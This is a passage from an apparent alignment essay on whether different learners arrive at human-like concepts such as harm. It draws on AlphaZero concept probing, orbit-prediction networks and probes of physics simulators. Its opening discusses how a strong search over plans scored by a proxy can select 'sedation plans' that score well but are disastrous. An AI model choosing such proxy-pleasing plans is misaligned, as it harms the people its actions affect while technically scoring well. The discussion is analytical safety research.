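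The danger depends on how hard the system searches, as the middle row of the table shows. Choosing at random from the top 1% still gives plans that score well, with a small risk of disaster. The risk is small only because sedation plans are rare among the million. If one plan in a hundred were a sedation plan, sedation plans would fill the top 1%.

### Do useful concepts recur?

Wentworth also defends a more hopeful view, that the world's structure leads very different learners to some of the same concepts. Natural latents are the formal version of this idea. If harm or consent is such a concept, a search has a good chance of finding it even in a model that never learned from people.

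AlphaZero is some of the best evidence for this view. Schut and colleagues tested their method on human-labeled concepts and found directions in AlphaZero that fitted new examples of human strategic themes about 92% of the time. AlphaZero had learned these themes without seeing a human game. But it had the same board, rules and aim as human players, which may be why it needed similar concepts.

The orbit networks partly support this view. The network that didn't learn Newton's concepts learned Kepler's, which a person had also found useful. This fits the idea of natural latents fairly well, because any long stretch of an orbit reveals the size and shape of the ellipse, while the force changes from moment to moment. But if the number of past positions a network can use determines which human concept it learns, someone who needs a particular concept can't count on finding it.

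Internò and colleagues also studied networks that predict simulated gases and stars. Where a network predicted well, a linear probe could recover the total internal energy, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.91 for the best networks in two simulations. In a third simulation, which all the networks predicted poorly, no correlation exceeded about 0.2. This suggests that physical concepts appear as a model becomes competent, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The networks received pressure as an input, and in the simplest of these simulations the total internal energy is 1.5 times the pressure summed over the whole region.

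The trained skull network counts against the view because it reproduced symmetry, an obvious regularity, without representing it in a unified way. A network trained to draw thousands of faces would benefit more from representing symmetry once and reusing it.

None of these networks needed a moral concept, so they are only indirect evidence about harm. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* describes a class of concepts that people invent for a purpose, such as the pawn in chess, which nobody would think of without the game. Harm may be partly like this, because what counts as harm depends on what is good for someone. A model that predicts human writing has to keep track of that, but a network that balances the load on a power grid might never need to, even though its decisions could leave a hospital without electricity.
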